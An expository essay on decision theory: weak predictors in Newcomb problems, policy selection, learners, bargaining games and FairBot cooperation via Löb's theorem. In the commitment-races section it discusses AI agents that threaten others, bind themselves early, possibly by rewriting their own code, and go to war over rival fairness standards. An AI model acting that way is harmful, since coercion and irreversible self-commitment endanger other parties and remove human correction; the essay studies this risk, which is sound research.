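The agent also adjusts to the predictor's rule for filling the opaque box. If the predictor fills it whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes just under 5% of the time and earn almost $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box, each percentage point of one-boxing adds $10,000 to the opaque box and costs the agent only $10, so the agent does best to one-box every time.

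These stage numbers are only an illustration. Demski argues that, as n grows without limit, the predictor will eventually forecast the agent correctly every time if the agent settles on one-boxing. At stage 20 the market does not yet trade statements about this particular encounter because they are too long, so the agent judges policies by how they do in a typical encounter where it chooses at stage 20.

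The researcher Paul Christiano said that policy selection looked very close to UDT2, Wei Dai's proposal for an agent that keeps asking which program to turn into. Demski agreed that policy selection probably doesn't solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong. The advantages of policy selection are that Demski could define it precisely and that f sets how much the agent ignores what it later learns.

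### How early is early enough?

Demski called the method "a dirty trick", though one that solved more problems at once than any other trick then known. It works if the agent chooses after its beliefs have become sensible and before it learns the fact it ought to ignore, but the theory does not specify when that is. An agent that chooses too early adopts a foolish policy, while one that waits too long already knows the forecast and has no reason to one-box.

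A slowly growing f protects better against early knowledge but greatly delays good judgement. If f(n) = log₂ n and the agent's early beliefs become sensible only at stage 1,000, n must reach about 2^1000, or roughly 10^301, before the agent judges well.

The same choice arises in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $100, and on tails it pays you $1,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. Once you know the coin came up heads, paying only loses you $100. If the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent using policy selection will pay if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). With a slower-growing f, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to compute, but it has to choose its policy while it still takes stranger possibilities seriously.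 Demski accepted this as a real trade-off and objected only that policy selection gives no guidance on how to make it.

In some problems, even an agent's first stage may be too late to choose a policy. Demski imagines a designer who wants an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if its code shows that it will. The agent would prefer not to plant them, but would rather do so than never exist. This is Drescher's problem, with existence in place of the million and the designer as the predictor. An agent that chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists will plant the flowers. But if it knows from the start, through its axioms or its senses, that it exists, it has no earlier stage at which to choose.

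Another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, asked whether the agent could look for problems like these at the beginning and decide as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for the agent to recognise such problems.

Richard Ngo later proposed adding another level, in which an even earlier stage decides how to use the early one. In the numerical example, stage 4 would decide how the agent should use stage 20, since the base-2 logarithm of 20 is a little over 4. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

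Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, argued that Ngo's extra levels only move the difficulty, because each one adds protection against harmful knowledge but also gives more power to a stage that knows very little. More generally, Soto wrote, an agent can choose foolishly at an early stage because it has learned too little, or undermine the bargain by learning too much. A rule that always stopped between the two would have to specify in advance which information to learn. Its designer could get this right only by luck or by thinking about the information, which would mean having already learned it.

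Soto's argument is informal but hard to get around, because any method for choosing the right stage itself takes thought. It rules out a method that works everywhere, but Soto allows that some choices of f will suit our world. If an agent meets only predictors with at least 1,000 stages and has sensible beliefs by stage 20, its designer has many workable stages to choose from. The choice is much harder when the agent doesn't know how fast its predictors are, because a predictor with only 10 stages cannot reproduce a choice made at stage 20.

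Policy selection may also fail on the troll bridge problem, whatever f is chosen. In this problem, an agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketched an argument from Löb's theorem that the agent will eventually prove that crossing is bad and stop crossing, however slowly f grows. Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that it needed more checking.

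### Ignoring some facts without refusing to learn

Soto made the case more broadly in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024). An agent doesn't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to act on. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence just as before, and if it doesn't, the agent has fixed its policy in advance.

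Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self has to decide which facts should affect the agent's later actions, and it may decide badly. Agents that start from different beliefs will also decide differently, which can lead them into conflict when they race to commit first.

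One commenter proposed the simple rule that an agent should act on everything it computes but remain updateless about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, but it is essentially the UDT agent that takes both boxes in Drescher's problem and leaves with $1,000. The commenter knew that the rule would give up some value but thought the loss acceptable because the alternative seemed so messy. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often an agent meets predictors that it can outcompute.

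*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a compromise. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it would revise its starting beliefs and reconsider its commitments in light of them. It would still keep its commitments when it learned facts it had merely been uncertain about.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that some such change is necessary. An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn what kind of world it lives in, but broad beliefs include strange worlds. Suppose the agent begins by giving a 50% chance to a world of lizards who will reward it richly for refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. A strictly updateless agent will refuse them even after years of evidence that it lives on Earth. Demski considers a requirement called eventual learning, under which the agent applies UDT using beliefs it held some time ago and replaces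 those beliefs with more recent ones as time passes. Every particular fact then eventually affects its decisions, after a delay.

The delay plays much the same role as f in policy selection, and the agent again has to choose the right length. An agent that meets a new predictor every week could still one-box if the delay is long enough that its standpoint does not yet include the new forecast when it chooses. Demski did not fully endorse eventual learning, and left open when ordinary UDT is compatible with it. The essay also suggests that an agent's hypotheses might bargain with one another, so that a world that requires endless sacrifices from the others would carry less weight. Demski published a further proposal, Geometric UDT, in November 2025. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, still describes researchers as looking for a way to combine updateless choice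 with learning.

### Testing theories about the predictor

Asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal that also uses logical inductors, has the agent test several theories about how its payoff depends on the kind of agent it is. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, calls each such theory an embedder. An embedder is a function that takes an agent and returns the payoff that this agent would receive. The agent has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, and does the following in each encounter:

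1. It estimates what each embedder would return for the agent itself, and discards any embedder whose answer differs from the payoffs it really gets.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much it could earn with the best strategy on its list.
3. It adopts the embedder that promises the most and plays the best strategy for it.

In Drescher's problem, the correct embedder puts the strategy in both the choice and the predictor's reasoning about the choice. It returns $1,000,000 for "always take one box" and $1,000 for "always take both". An agent that learns to use this embedder one-boxes without random experiments.

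The agent may not learn to use the correct embedder, though. A rival embedder could change the choice but keep whatever forecast the predictor actually made. It would always pass the first test, because it returns the true payoff for the agent itself. While the agent is one-boxing, the rival gives a payoff of $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, which is higher than the correct embedder gives. The agent switches, the predictor learns to expect two-boxing, and the rival's payoff falls to $1,000. The correct embedder then looks better again, and the agent may go back and forth without settling.

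Diffractor also found a counterexample to a theorem about the proposal, which said that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list if the payoff depends only on the action. In the counterexample, the predictor works out which of two boxes an agent using this theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is also shiny and worth $10. Anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff, so the problem meets the theorem's condition. Yet an agent that always takes the plain box averages about $500, while the agent using the theory averages about $5. It also matters that the list is finite. With infinitely many embedders, the agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because some embedder would always predict a good payoff from the next press.

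### When the predictor copies the last round

Learning is much easier when the same agent and predictor meet repeatedly and the predictor bases its predictions on the agent's past choices. Suppose the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice. The agent can easily simulate this predictor, but it still has a good reason to take one box. Taking both boxes now gains it $1,000 but leaves the opaque box empty next time, which costs it $1,000,000.

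Let d be the discount factor, which measures how much the agent values a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. One-boxing pays when

d × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

or when d is greater than 0.001. An agent would have to care extraordinarily little about the next round to take both boxes. The threshold equals the minimum sensitivity in the one-shot problem because both weigh the same $1,000 against the same million. If the predictor copies imperfectly, the agent has to multiply d by the predictor's sensitivity to the last choice, and one-boxing pays when the product is above 0.001.

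The more slowly the predictor learns, the more patient an agent must be to benefit from one-boxing. Suppose the box starts empty and the predictor fills it only after k one-boxing rounds in a row. With a discount factor of d, an agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,000 a round, worth $1,000 / (1 − d) in total. An agent that always takes one box gets nothing for k rounds and $1,000,000 a round after that, worth d^k × $1,000,000 / (1 − d). One-boxing is therefore better when d^k is greater than 0.001, which requires d to be above about 0.50 for k = 10 and above about 0.93 for k = 100.

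Even a CDT agent would one-box in these cases, because its choice causally affects the next forecast. Repetition removes the conflict between evaluating acts and evaluating procedures if the predictor responds to past choices and the agent cares enough about later rounds.

### Steep discounting and the last round

Demski and the learning theorist Vanessa Kosoy debated how far this applies in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy argued that it makes little sense to ask how an agent should choose without asking how it learned about the predictor. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, Kosoy wrote, any reinforcement learner will learn to take one box because doing so earns more money. In the agent's learned model of the world, taking one box causes the million to appear, whatever the physics of the situation.

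Demski asked what would happen in Drescher's problem, where the predictor is much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that enough one-boxing fills the box, and will settle on one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will settle on two-boxing. Kosoy also doubted that every weak predictor deserves an agent's cooperation. In the extreme case, the predictor is a single line of code that always defects, with a comment claiming that it does so because it knows you will defect.

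Demski then supposed that the rounds are so far apart, or the agent so impatient, that $1,000 now outweighs everything one-boxing would bring later. Such an agent takes both boxes every time, while wishing it were an agent that predictably takes one. Kosoy saw no mistake in this, because the agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later and gets what it prefers. Demski agreed for the case where the predictor's first forecast is fixed or random.

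Demski and Kosoy still disagreed about a predictor that can study the agent before the first round. Demski argued that such a predictor could learn from similar problems and see the early steps of the agent's reasoning. A predictable one-boxer would then find a full box straight away, so impatience would not justify two-boxing. Kosoy objected that a much more powerful agent could always make the forecast wrong, and asked how the agent would know that the first forecast was reliable. Demski replied that an agent that only wants money has no reason to defy the forecast, and that it could learn when to decide early by spending the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind.

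A known last round raises a similar difficulty. Suppose there are ten rounds and the opaque box starts full. Against a predictor that copies the previous round, a patient agent takes one box nine times and both boxes at the end, for a total of $10,001,000. The agent does worse against a predictor that reasons about it. That predictor can deduce that the agent will take both boxes in round ten, whatever happened before, so it will leave the opaque box empty. The agent's choice in round nine then has no effect on round ten, so the agent takes both boxes in round nine too, which the predictor can also deduce. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the agent finds an empty box in all ten rounds and collects $10,000. If the predictor knew that the agent was committed to one-boxing, the agent would collect $10,000,000. Demski pointed to this unravelling as a reason not to rely on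 future rounds alone.

Kosoy then described a learner that could cooperate with a weaker predictor that examines its program. In every round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate its next move. The predictor succeeds if the agent runs no program that requires too much computation for the predictor to simulate. The agent can learn that the predictor will cooperate if the agent avoids such programs and cooperates, and it can settle on doing so.

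This rule covers only part of the agent's environment, since it doesn't specify what the predictor will do if the agent runs something that takes a lot of compute. Kosoy's theory of learning, infra-Bayesianism, allows such partial hypotheses because an agent often cannot assume that any of its hypotheses fully describes the world, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The learner gives weight to the payoff that each partial hypothesis guarantees. Here it can guarantee itself the reward for mutual cooperation by limiting its own computing, as an agent also had to do in the limited predictor problem.

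### Where reinforcement learners can settle

Kosoy's remark that any reinforcement learner will one-box holds only for some predictors. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In their problems, the reward depends on the action and directly on the learner's policy, which is the probability it gives to each action.

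One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it chose, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks best because it causes fewer accidents. Once many cars drive carefully and people know it, drivers start cutting them off. Like a weak predictor, these drivers know the car's general habits but not its next move.

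In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the learner takes one box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the other box always contains 5. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But for every value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that compares actions will keep shifting towards two-boxing until it earns only 5.

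Bell and colleagues proved that some learners can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. The result applies if the learner's estimates become accurate and it takes the best-looking action with a probability that approaches 1. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. Standard methods, including Q-learning, meet the conditions if the learner keeps trying every action and its rewards vary smoothly with its policy. A learner that stops experimenting could get stuck on one-boxing, because it would no longer gather the evidence that favours taking both.

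The theorem by Bell and colleagues doesn't contradict Kosoy when the predictor foresees each choice. They note that Newcomb's problem is then an ordinary learning problem, in which one-boxing in any round pays more on average. The problem is also ordinary when the predictor copies the learner's last choice, if the learner keeps track of that choice and values later rewards. The theorem applies when the predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not which action it will take. The learner then goes wrong for the reason Garrabrant gave, which is that its experiments don't change the forecast.

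Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects you to be in. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes its current favourite action can't adopt this policy, so it never converges. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which even learners that shift more gradually between actions almost surely fail to converge.

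In experiments with an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, gradual learners reliably found the best policy, choosing one city two-thirds of the time, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. This policy was also ratifiable, unlike the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

A learner can avoid the trap by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners came to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. They also cite more recent methods that estimate a policy's value directly, though they thought it unclear how practical these would be. In their version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner would take one box, because always taking one earns it 10 and always taking both earns it 5.

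## Dividing ten dollars with a player who can predict you

The predictors in Newcomb's problem have no stake in who gets the money. In a negotiation, the weaker party wants a share and can exploit what it knows about how the stronger party reasons.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) discuss a game they credit to Slepnev. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent follows UDT and can fully simulate the human. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and reasons that it will foresee a 9 and write 1. The human therefore writes 9, the agent writes 1, and the human gets $9 while the agent gets $1. Slepnev called this the stupid winner paradox, since two superintelligences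 would presumably have taken $5 each.

Judged as an act, the agent's choice is correct, because when the human writes 9, writing 1 earns the agent $1 and any other number earns it nothing. The human can't safely ask for more than 9. If the human asks for 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0 and let the human have the $10.

Like Drescher's predictor, the human relies on the general fact that the agent will work out what the other party has done and then choose its best response. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage".

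The agent's foresight hurts it only because the human knows about it. Suppose that when the human demands 9, the agent foresees this with probability p and writes 1, and otherwise writes 5. Demanding 9 earns the human 9p dollars on average, while writing 5 earns $5 for certain, so demanding 9 is better only if p is above 5/9, or about 56%. An agent that is right half the time would therefore get $5, while one that is always right would get $1.

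### A game of Chicken

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) presents a three-dollar version of the game as a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Commenters objected that defecting is the better move in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the other player does, whereas here the best answer to a greedy demand is a modest one. They thought the game was closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, a driver who swerves loses face, and they crash if neither swerves. The resemblance to Chicken is clearest if players of the ten-dollar game can write only 1 or 9.

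| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | $1 each | Human $1, agent $9 |
| Human writes 9 | Human $9, agent $1 | Nothing for either |

The match isn't exact. A driver who swerves would like the other driver to swerve too, but a player who writes 1 gets $1 either way.

One commenter observed that if you play Chicken with God, God loses, because God foresees that you have resolved not to swerve and so has to swerve. Against an ordinary opponent, you would need to do something more drastic, such as throwing your steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that players can often gain by visibly giving up some of their options.

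Another commenter objected that the human in the ten-dollar game never made a binding commitment. The reply was that an accurate prediction affects the opponent the same way, because it rules out every number except 9. The result would be the same if the human showed the agent the number and left the room.

The human doesn't need to be bound, because 9 is the best answer to 1. Neither player would want to change their number after seeing the other's, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. But every other pair that adds up to 10, including 5 and 5, is also a Nash equilibrium. When one player can predict the other and both know it, they end up at an equilibrium that favours the player whose move is predictable.

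### Would a rock do as well?

A rock resting on the accelerator would also win at Chicken, which some commenters took to show that stupidity can be an advantage. Others answered that a rock has no preferences and nothing to lose, so it can't win anything. An early response to Slepnev's game was that its description turns the weaker player into a rock with a 9 painted on it, so the result shouldn't surprise anyone.

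But the human writes 9 because the agent will give way. If the agent had a different procedure and the human knew it, the human might write something else, while the number on the rock would still be 9. So whether the agent should give way depends on how likely its opponent is to respond to its procedure.

### Refusing to give way

Suppose the human knows that the agent writes 5 against any demand above 5. Demanding more than 5 then earns the human nothing, so a human who reasons about this will write 5, and the agent gets $5 instead of $1. If the human writes 9 regardless, both players get nothing, and the agent loses the $1 it could have had by writing 1.

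Let r be the share of opponents who recognise a firm agent and write 5 against it. The rest always demand 9, and everyone demands 9 from an agent that gives way. The firm agent earns 5r dollars on average and the yielding agent earns $1, so firmness is the better procedure when r is above 0.2. The required sensitivity is 200 times higher than in Newcomb's problem because the possible gain is much smaller relative to what the agent gives up.

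In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a policy of refusing to pay works. A researcher who can predict an AI system threatens it with a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only when quite sure of being paid. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher releases it. An agent that chooses its policy in advance refuses to pay, so the researcher never releases the virus. UDT also recommends refusing here, but it gives in in the ten-dollar game because, as in Drescher's problem, it treats what it has calculated as settled. To hold out for $5, it would need something like policy selection.

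In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which refusing to give in to threats is a good policy but a bad act. Someone on your island has a bomb, always carries out threats, and has enslaved you by threatening to blow you both up. Parfit thought it would be rational to turn yourself into a person who visibly ignores threats, because that would almost certainly end your slavery. But suppose the other person forgets that you have changed and threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. You ignore the threat and both of you die. Parfit judged that ignoring the threat was irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who would ignore it.

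### Giving way some of the time

The agent can also yield at random. If it yields to a demand of $9 with probability p, the human earns 9p dollars on average, which is less than $5 whenever p is below 5/9. If p is 55%, the human averages $4.95 and would do slightly better by asking for $5. Against a human who demands $9 regardless, the agent averages 55 cents instead of nothing. For any demand of d dollars above $5, the agent should yield with a probability just under 5/d.

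*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed an earlier version of this idea, without randomness, in which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In the paper's example, a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each side 8. An agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side would have done better under the fair deal.

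Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should get the amount the other player thinks is fair for them. If both players think they deserve $6 of the $10, each gets $4 and $2 goes to waste. This wastes less, but players lose nothing by exaggerating their claims, so a little spite or a small error could make them do it, whereas exaggerating costs them money under Yudkowsky's rule.

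*Ultimatum Game*, a web entry, attributes the random version to Yudkowsky. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $10, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An agent that has simulated the human is in the responder's position because it knows the human's demand before it answers. The entry gives acceptance rates from one experiment. These can be compared with the highest rates that would give proposers no reason to make low offers.

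| Offer to responder | Highest rate that doesn't reward the offer | Actual acceptance rate | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83.3% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55.6% | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse very low offers far more often than the policy requires. The entry suggests that this may make sense if some responders accept low offers, because a proposer might otherwise make a low offer in the hope of meeting one of them.

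People also accept $2 much more readily when they know that the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more. The same distinction applies to machines and natural objects. The entry recommends giving way no more than 55% of the time to a robot that somebody designed to reject anything below $9, because otherwise people would have a reason to build such robots. But a farmer shouldn't refuse to harvest a field because its yield is unfairly small. Similarly, the discussion of *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (Samin, 2024) concludes that you should swerve to avoid a boulder if your habit of swerving doesn't affect how many boulders come your way. The difficult cases are those where somebody may have disguised a robot as a boulder.

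Random refusal deters the human only if the human knows about it. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* pointed out that players in a standard ultimatum experiment meet once, can't communicate and know little about each other. A weaker predictor may have the same trouble. Suppose the human thinks there is a probability b that the agent follows the 55% policy and a probability 1 − b that it always gives way. Demanding 9 then earns

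b × $4.95 + (1 − b) × $9,

which falls below $5 only if b is above about 98.8%. An agent that refuses more often can deter a less certain human, but it earns less from one who never backs down.

| How often the agent gives way to a 9 | Its average against a human who always demands 9 | How sure a human must be of the policy before asking for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | $0.55 | 98.8% |
| 30% of the time | $0.30 | 63.5% |
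| Never | $0 | 44.4% |

An agent should therefore give way close to 5/9 of the time only if its opponents can read its policy very well, and less often against weaker predictors.

### The race to commit first

A policy of refusing works only if the other side takes it into account, so each side has a reason to settle its policy first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that the result could be disastrous. The argument concerns agents that judge their options only by the consequences, regardless of how the options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can take most of the gains.

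Kokotajlo explains that moving first in this sense depends on what each agent has learned about the others by the time it chooses, and has little to do with clock time. An agent that simulates the human and then responds is moving second, even if it writes its number down an hour before the human does.

Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little, although they would all do better if everyone learned more first. Two players who both commit to demanding $9 get nothing. Players who only want to protect themselves can also get nothing, for instance if one vows never to accept less than $5 and the other never less than $6. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that adopt slightly different standards of fairness, resolve to punish anyone who violates them, and end up at war when they meet years later. Humans can rarely bind themselves so firmly, but a program could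 do it by changing its own code.

Policy selection doesn't prevent this when both sides use it, because each has to choose its policy before it understands the other's. Demski came to see such agents as competing to make their decisions with the least information.

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments would get into such a race. If the agent accepts a demand for $6 slightly less than 5/6 of the time, the other side earns less than $5 on average by making it, no matter how early it committed. Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably handle these cases well, but wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would be rational in this way. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that there was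 no derivation from first principles.

The policy also assumes a standard of fairness, and an opponent with a different standard can use the same policy against the agent. Suppose the human sincerely believes that a fair split gives the human $9 and the agent $1. If the agent demands $5, the human could give way less than a fifth of the time, so that the agent would average less than $1 by making that demand. Each player is then giving the other a reason to back down, and the policy doesn't determine who should.

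In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to agree closely enough about bargaining to avoid this problem. Conditional commitments can prevent crude mistakes, but agents still have a reason to limit how much their decisions depend on one another's. Even so, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that should leave every side at least as well off, regardless of who gets the larger share.

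Another reply to Kokotajlo was that a commitment affects only those who learn of it. In a game of chicken, a driver who puts on a blindfold removes the other driver's reason to throw away the steering wheel. In the ten-dollar game, the agent could decline to simulate the human and write 5, and a human who knew this would also write 5. But the human would have to know that the agent hadn't run the simulation, which is hard to establish when the agent could run it at any moment.

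## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs of unequal power

In the ten-dollar game, the players compete over how to divide a gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation would benefit both players equally, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Critch uses these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 each | You 0, opponent 3 |
| Defect | You 3, opponent 0 | 1 each |

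Suppose two programs play once and can read each other's code. Each program is then both a predictor and an agent that the other predicts. The simplest program that can cooperate safely is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate with each other, but CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1. Adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, so CliqueBot is little use to programs of unequal power, whose code will normally differ.

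### FairBot and Löb's theorem

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, study a program that looks at what its opponent does instead of how somebody wrote it:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if a proof exists that opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If FairBot's axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is hard to foresee because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of what happens when two FairBots meet. About 95% expected the proof search to fail and the programs to defect.

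Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so it can prove that both cooperate.

The argument avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate".

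1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove Ψ and also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together these imply that both FairBots cooperate, so that conclusion has a proof too.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
3. So if Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ asserts, so the argument has just proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

LaVictoire and colleagues note that FairBots with incompatible proof systems still cooperate if both systems include a common core strong enough for this argument. Stronger axioms mattered a great deal to the agents that faced a proof-searching predictor, but those agents computed the forecast and then acted on it, whereas FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

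Under act-level evaluation, FairBot's cooperation is a mistake. Once it has found its proof, it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting, since its move has no causal effect on the other program. Critch replies that no program can get 3 against FairBot. A powerful program that works out its opponent's move and then plays the best response will always defect, so FairBot finds no proof that the program cooperates and defects too, and both get 1.

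### Programs with different limits

FairBot as described may search forever. Critch gives it a limit of k characters per proof and replaces Löb's theorem with a bounded version. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose the system can prove that, for every k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

The system can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that f(k) grows faster than E(c × log k) for every constant c. Here E(x) is the number of characters the system needs to prove that a given proof of x characters exists. If p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", f(k) can be k, so two FairBots with a high enough limit cooperate.

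A more general theorem covers programs with different designs and different limits, m and n. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most

m + G(ℓ)

characters, where m is the program's own limit, ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. The theorem has two conditions:

- Some function f(k) grows faster than E(c × log k), for every constant c, but more slowly than k.
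- G(ℓ) is greater than 6 × f(2^ℓ).

For any two G-fair designs there is then a threshold r such that the programs cooperate whenever m and n are both above r.

The limits can therefore differ enormously. One general proof covers every pair of limits above r, and applying it to a particular pair mainly requires writing down the two numbers. If the stronger program's limit is 10^100, that number has 333 binary digits, so it lengthens the weaker program's proof by several hundred characters. The term G(ℓ) allows for opponents whose limits are so large that the weaker program could not otherwise write them down within its permitted proof length. Such a number also makes the opponent's code longer, and the permitted proof length grows with the length of that code.

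Nobody has calculated how large r must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem even for two copies of FairBot. There is an obvious lower limit, because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to identify the programs. The size of the extra term depends heavily on E. Critch expects E(x) to be roughly proportional to x in a well-designed system. Then f(k) = (log₂ k)² grows fast enough, and an opponent with 1,000 characters of code requires about 6 million extra characters.

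In July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem while checking problems for Levine, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem in the proof checker Lean, for a specific system based on PA. It shows only that E(x) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem, but if E really grew that fast, f(k) would have to be something like (log₂ k)^17, and the same opponent would need 6 × 10^51 extra characters. The match-ups checked in the paper also give both programs the same limit, so the result for unequal limits still rests on Critch's argument.

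Programs of unequal power can still cooperate as long as the weaker one can complete the proof. But the weaker program may fall short of r, or be unable to extend its search when its opponent's code is long. An exhaustive search may also take too long, as it can against a limited predictor. Critch and colleagues point out, however, that two FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first. A stronger program could therefore help a weaker one by finding the proof and sharing it, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

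### When the weaker program cannot finish the proof

Suppose the weaker program is a FairBot that can only search proofs of up to 10,000 characters, and the shortest proof that the stronger program cooperates would take a million. The weaker program finds no proof and defects. If the stronger program is also a FairBot, it finds no proof that the weaker one cooperates, so it defects too and both get 1. The stronger program's designer could replace it with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The weaker program can easily prove this, so it cooperates and both get 2.

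Critch and colleagues describe FairBot as rewarding legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that it can verify within its limit. It doesn't reward a cooperative program whose "spaghetti code" it cannot analyse.

CooperateBot is a risky replacement, though, because it gets 0 against any program that always defects and against PrudentBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues designed to exploit unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects.

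The sensitivity rule shows when the risk is worth taking. Let q1 be the probability that opponents cooperate with a program that always cooperates, and q2 the probability that they cooperate with one that always defects. The first program earns 2q1 on average, and the second earns 3q2 + (1 − q2), or 1 + 2q2. Always cooperating is therefore the better procedure when

q1 − q2 > 0.5,

a sensitivity 500 times higher than Newcomb's problem requires.

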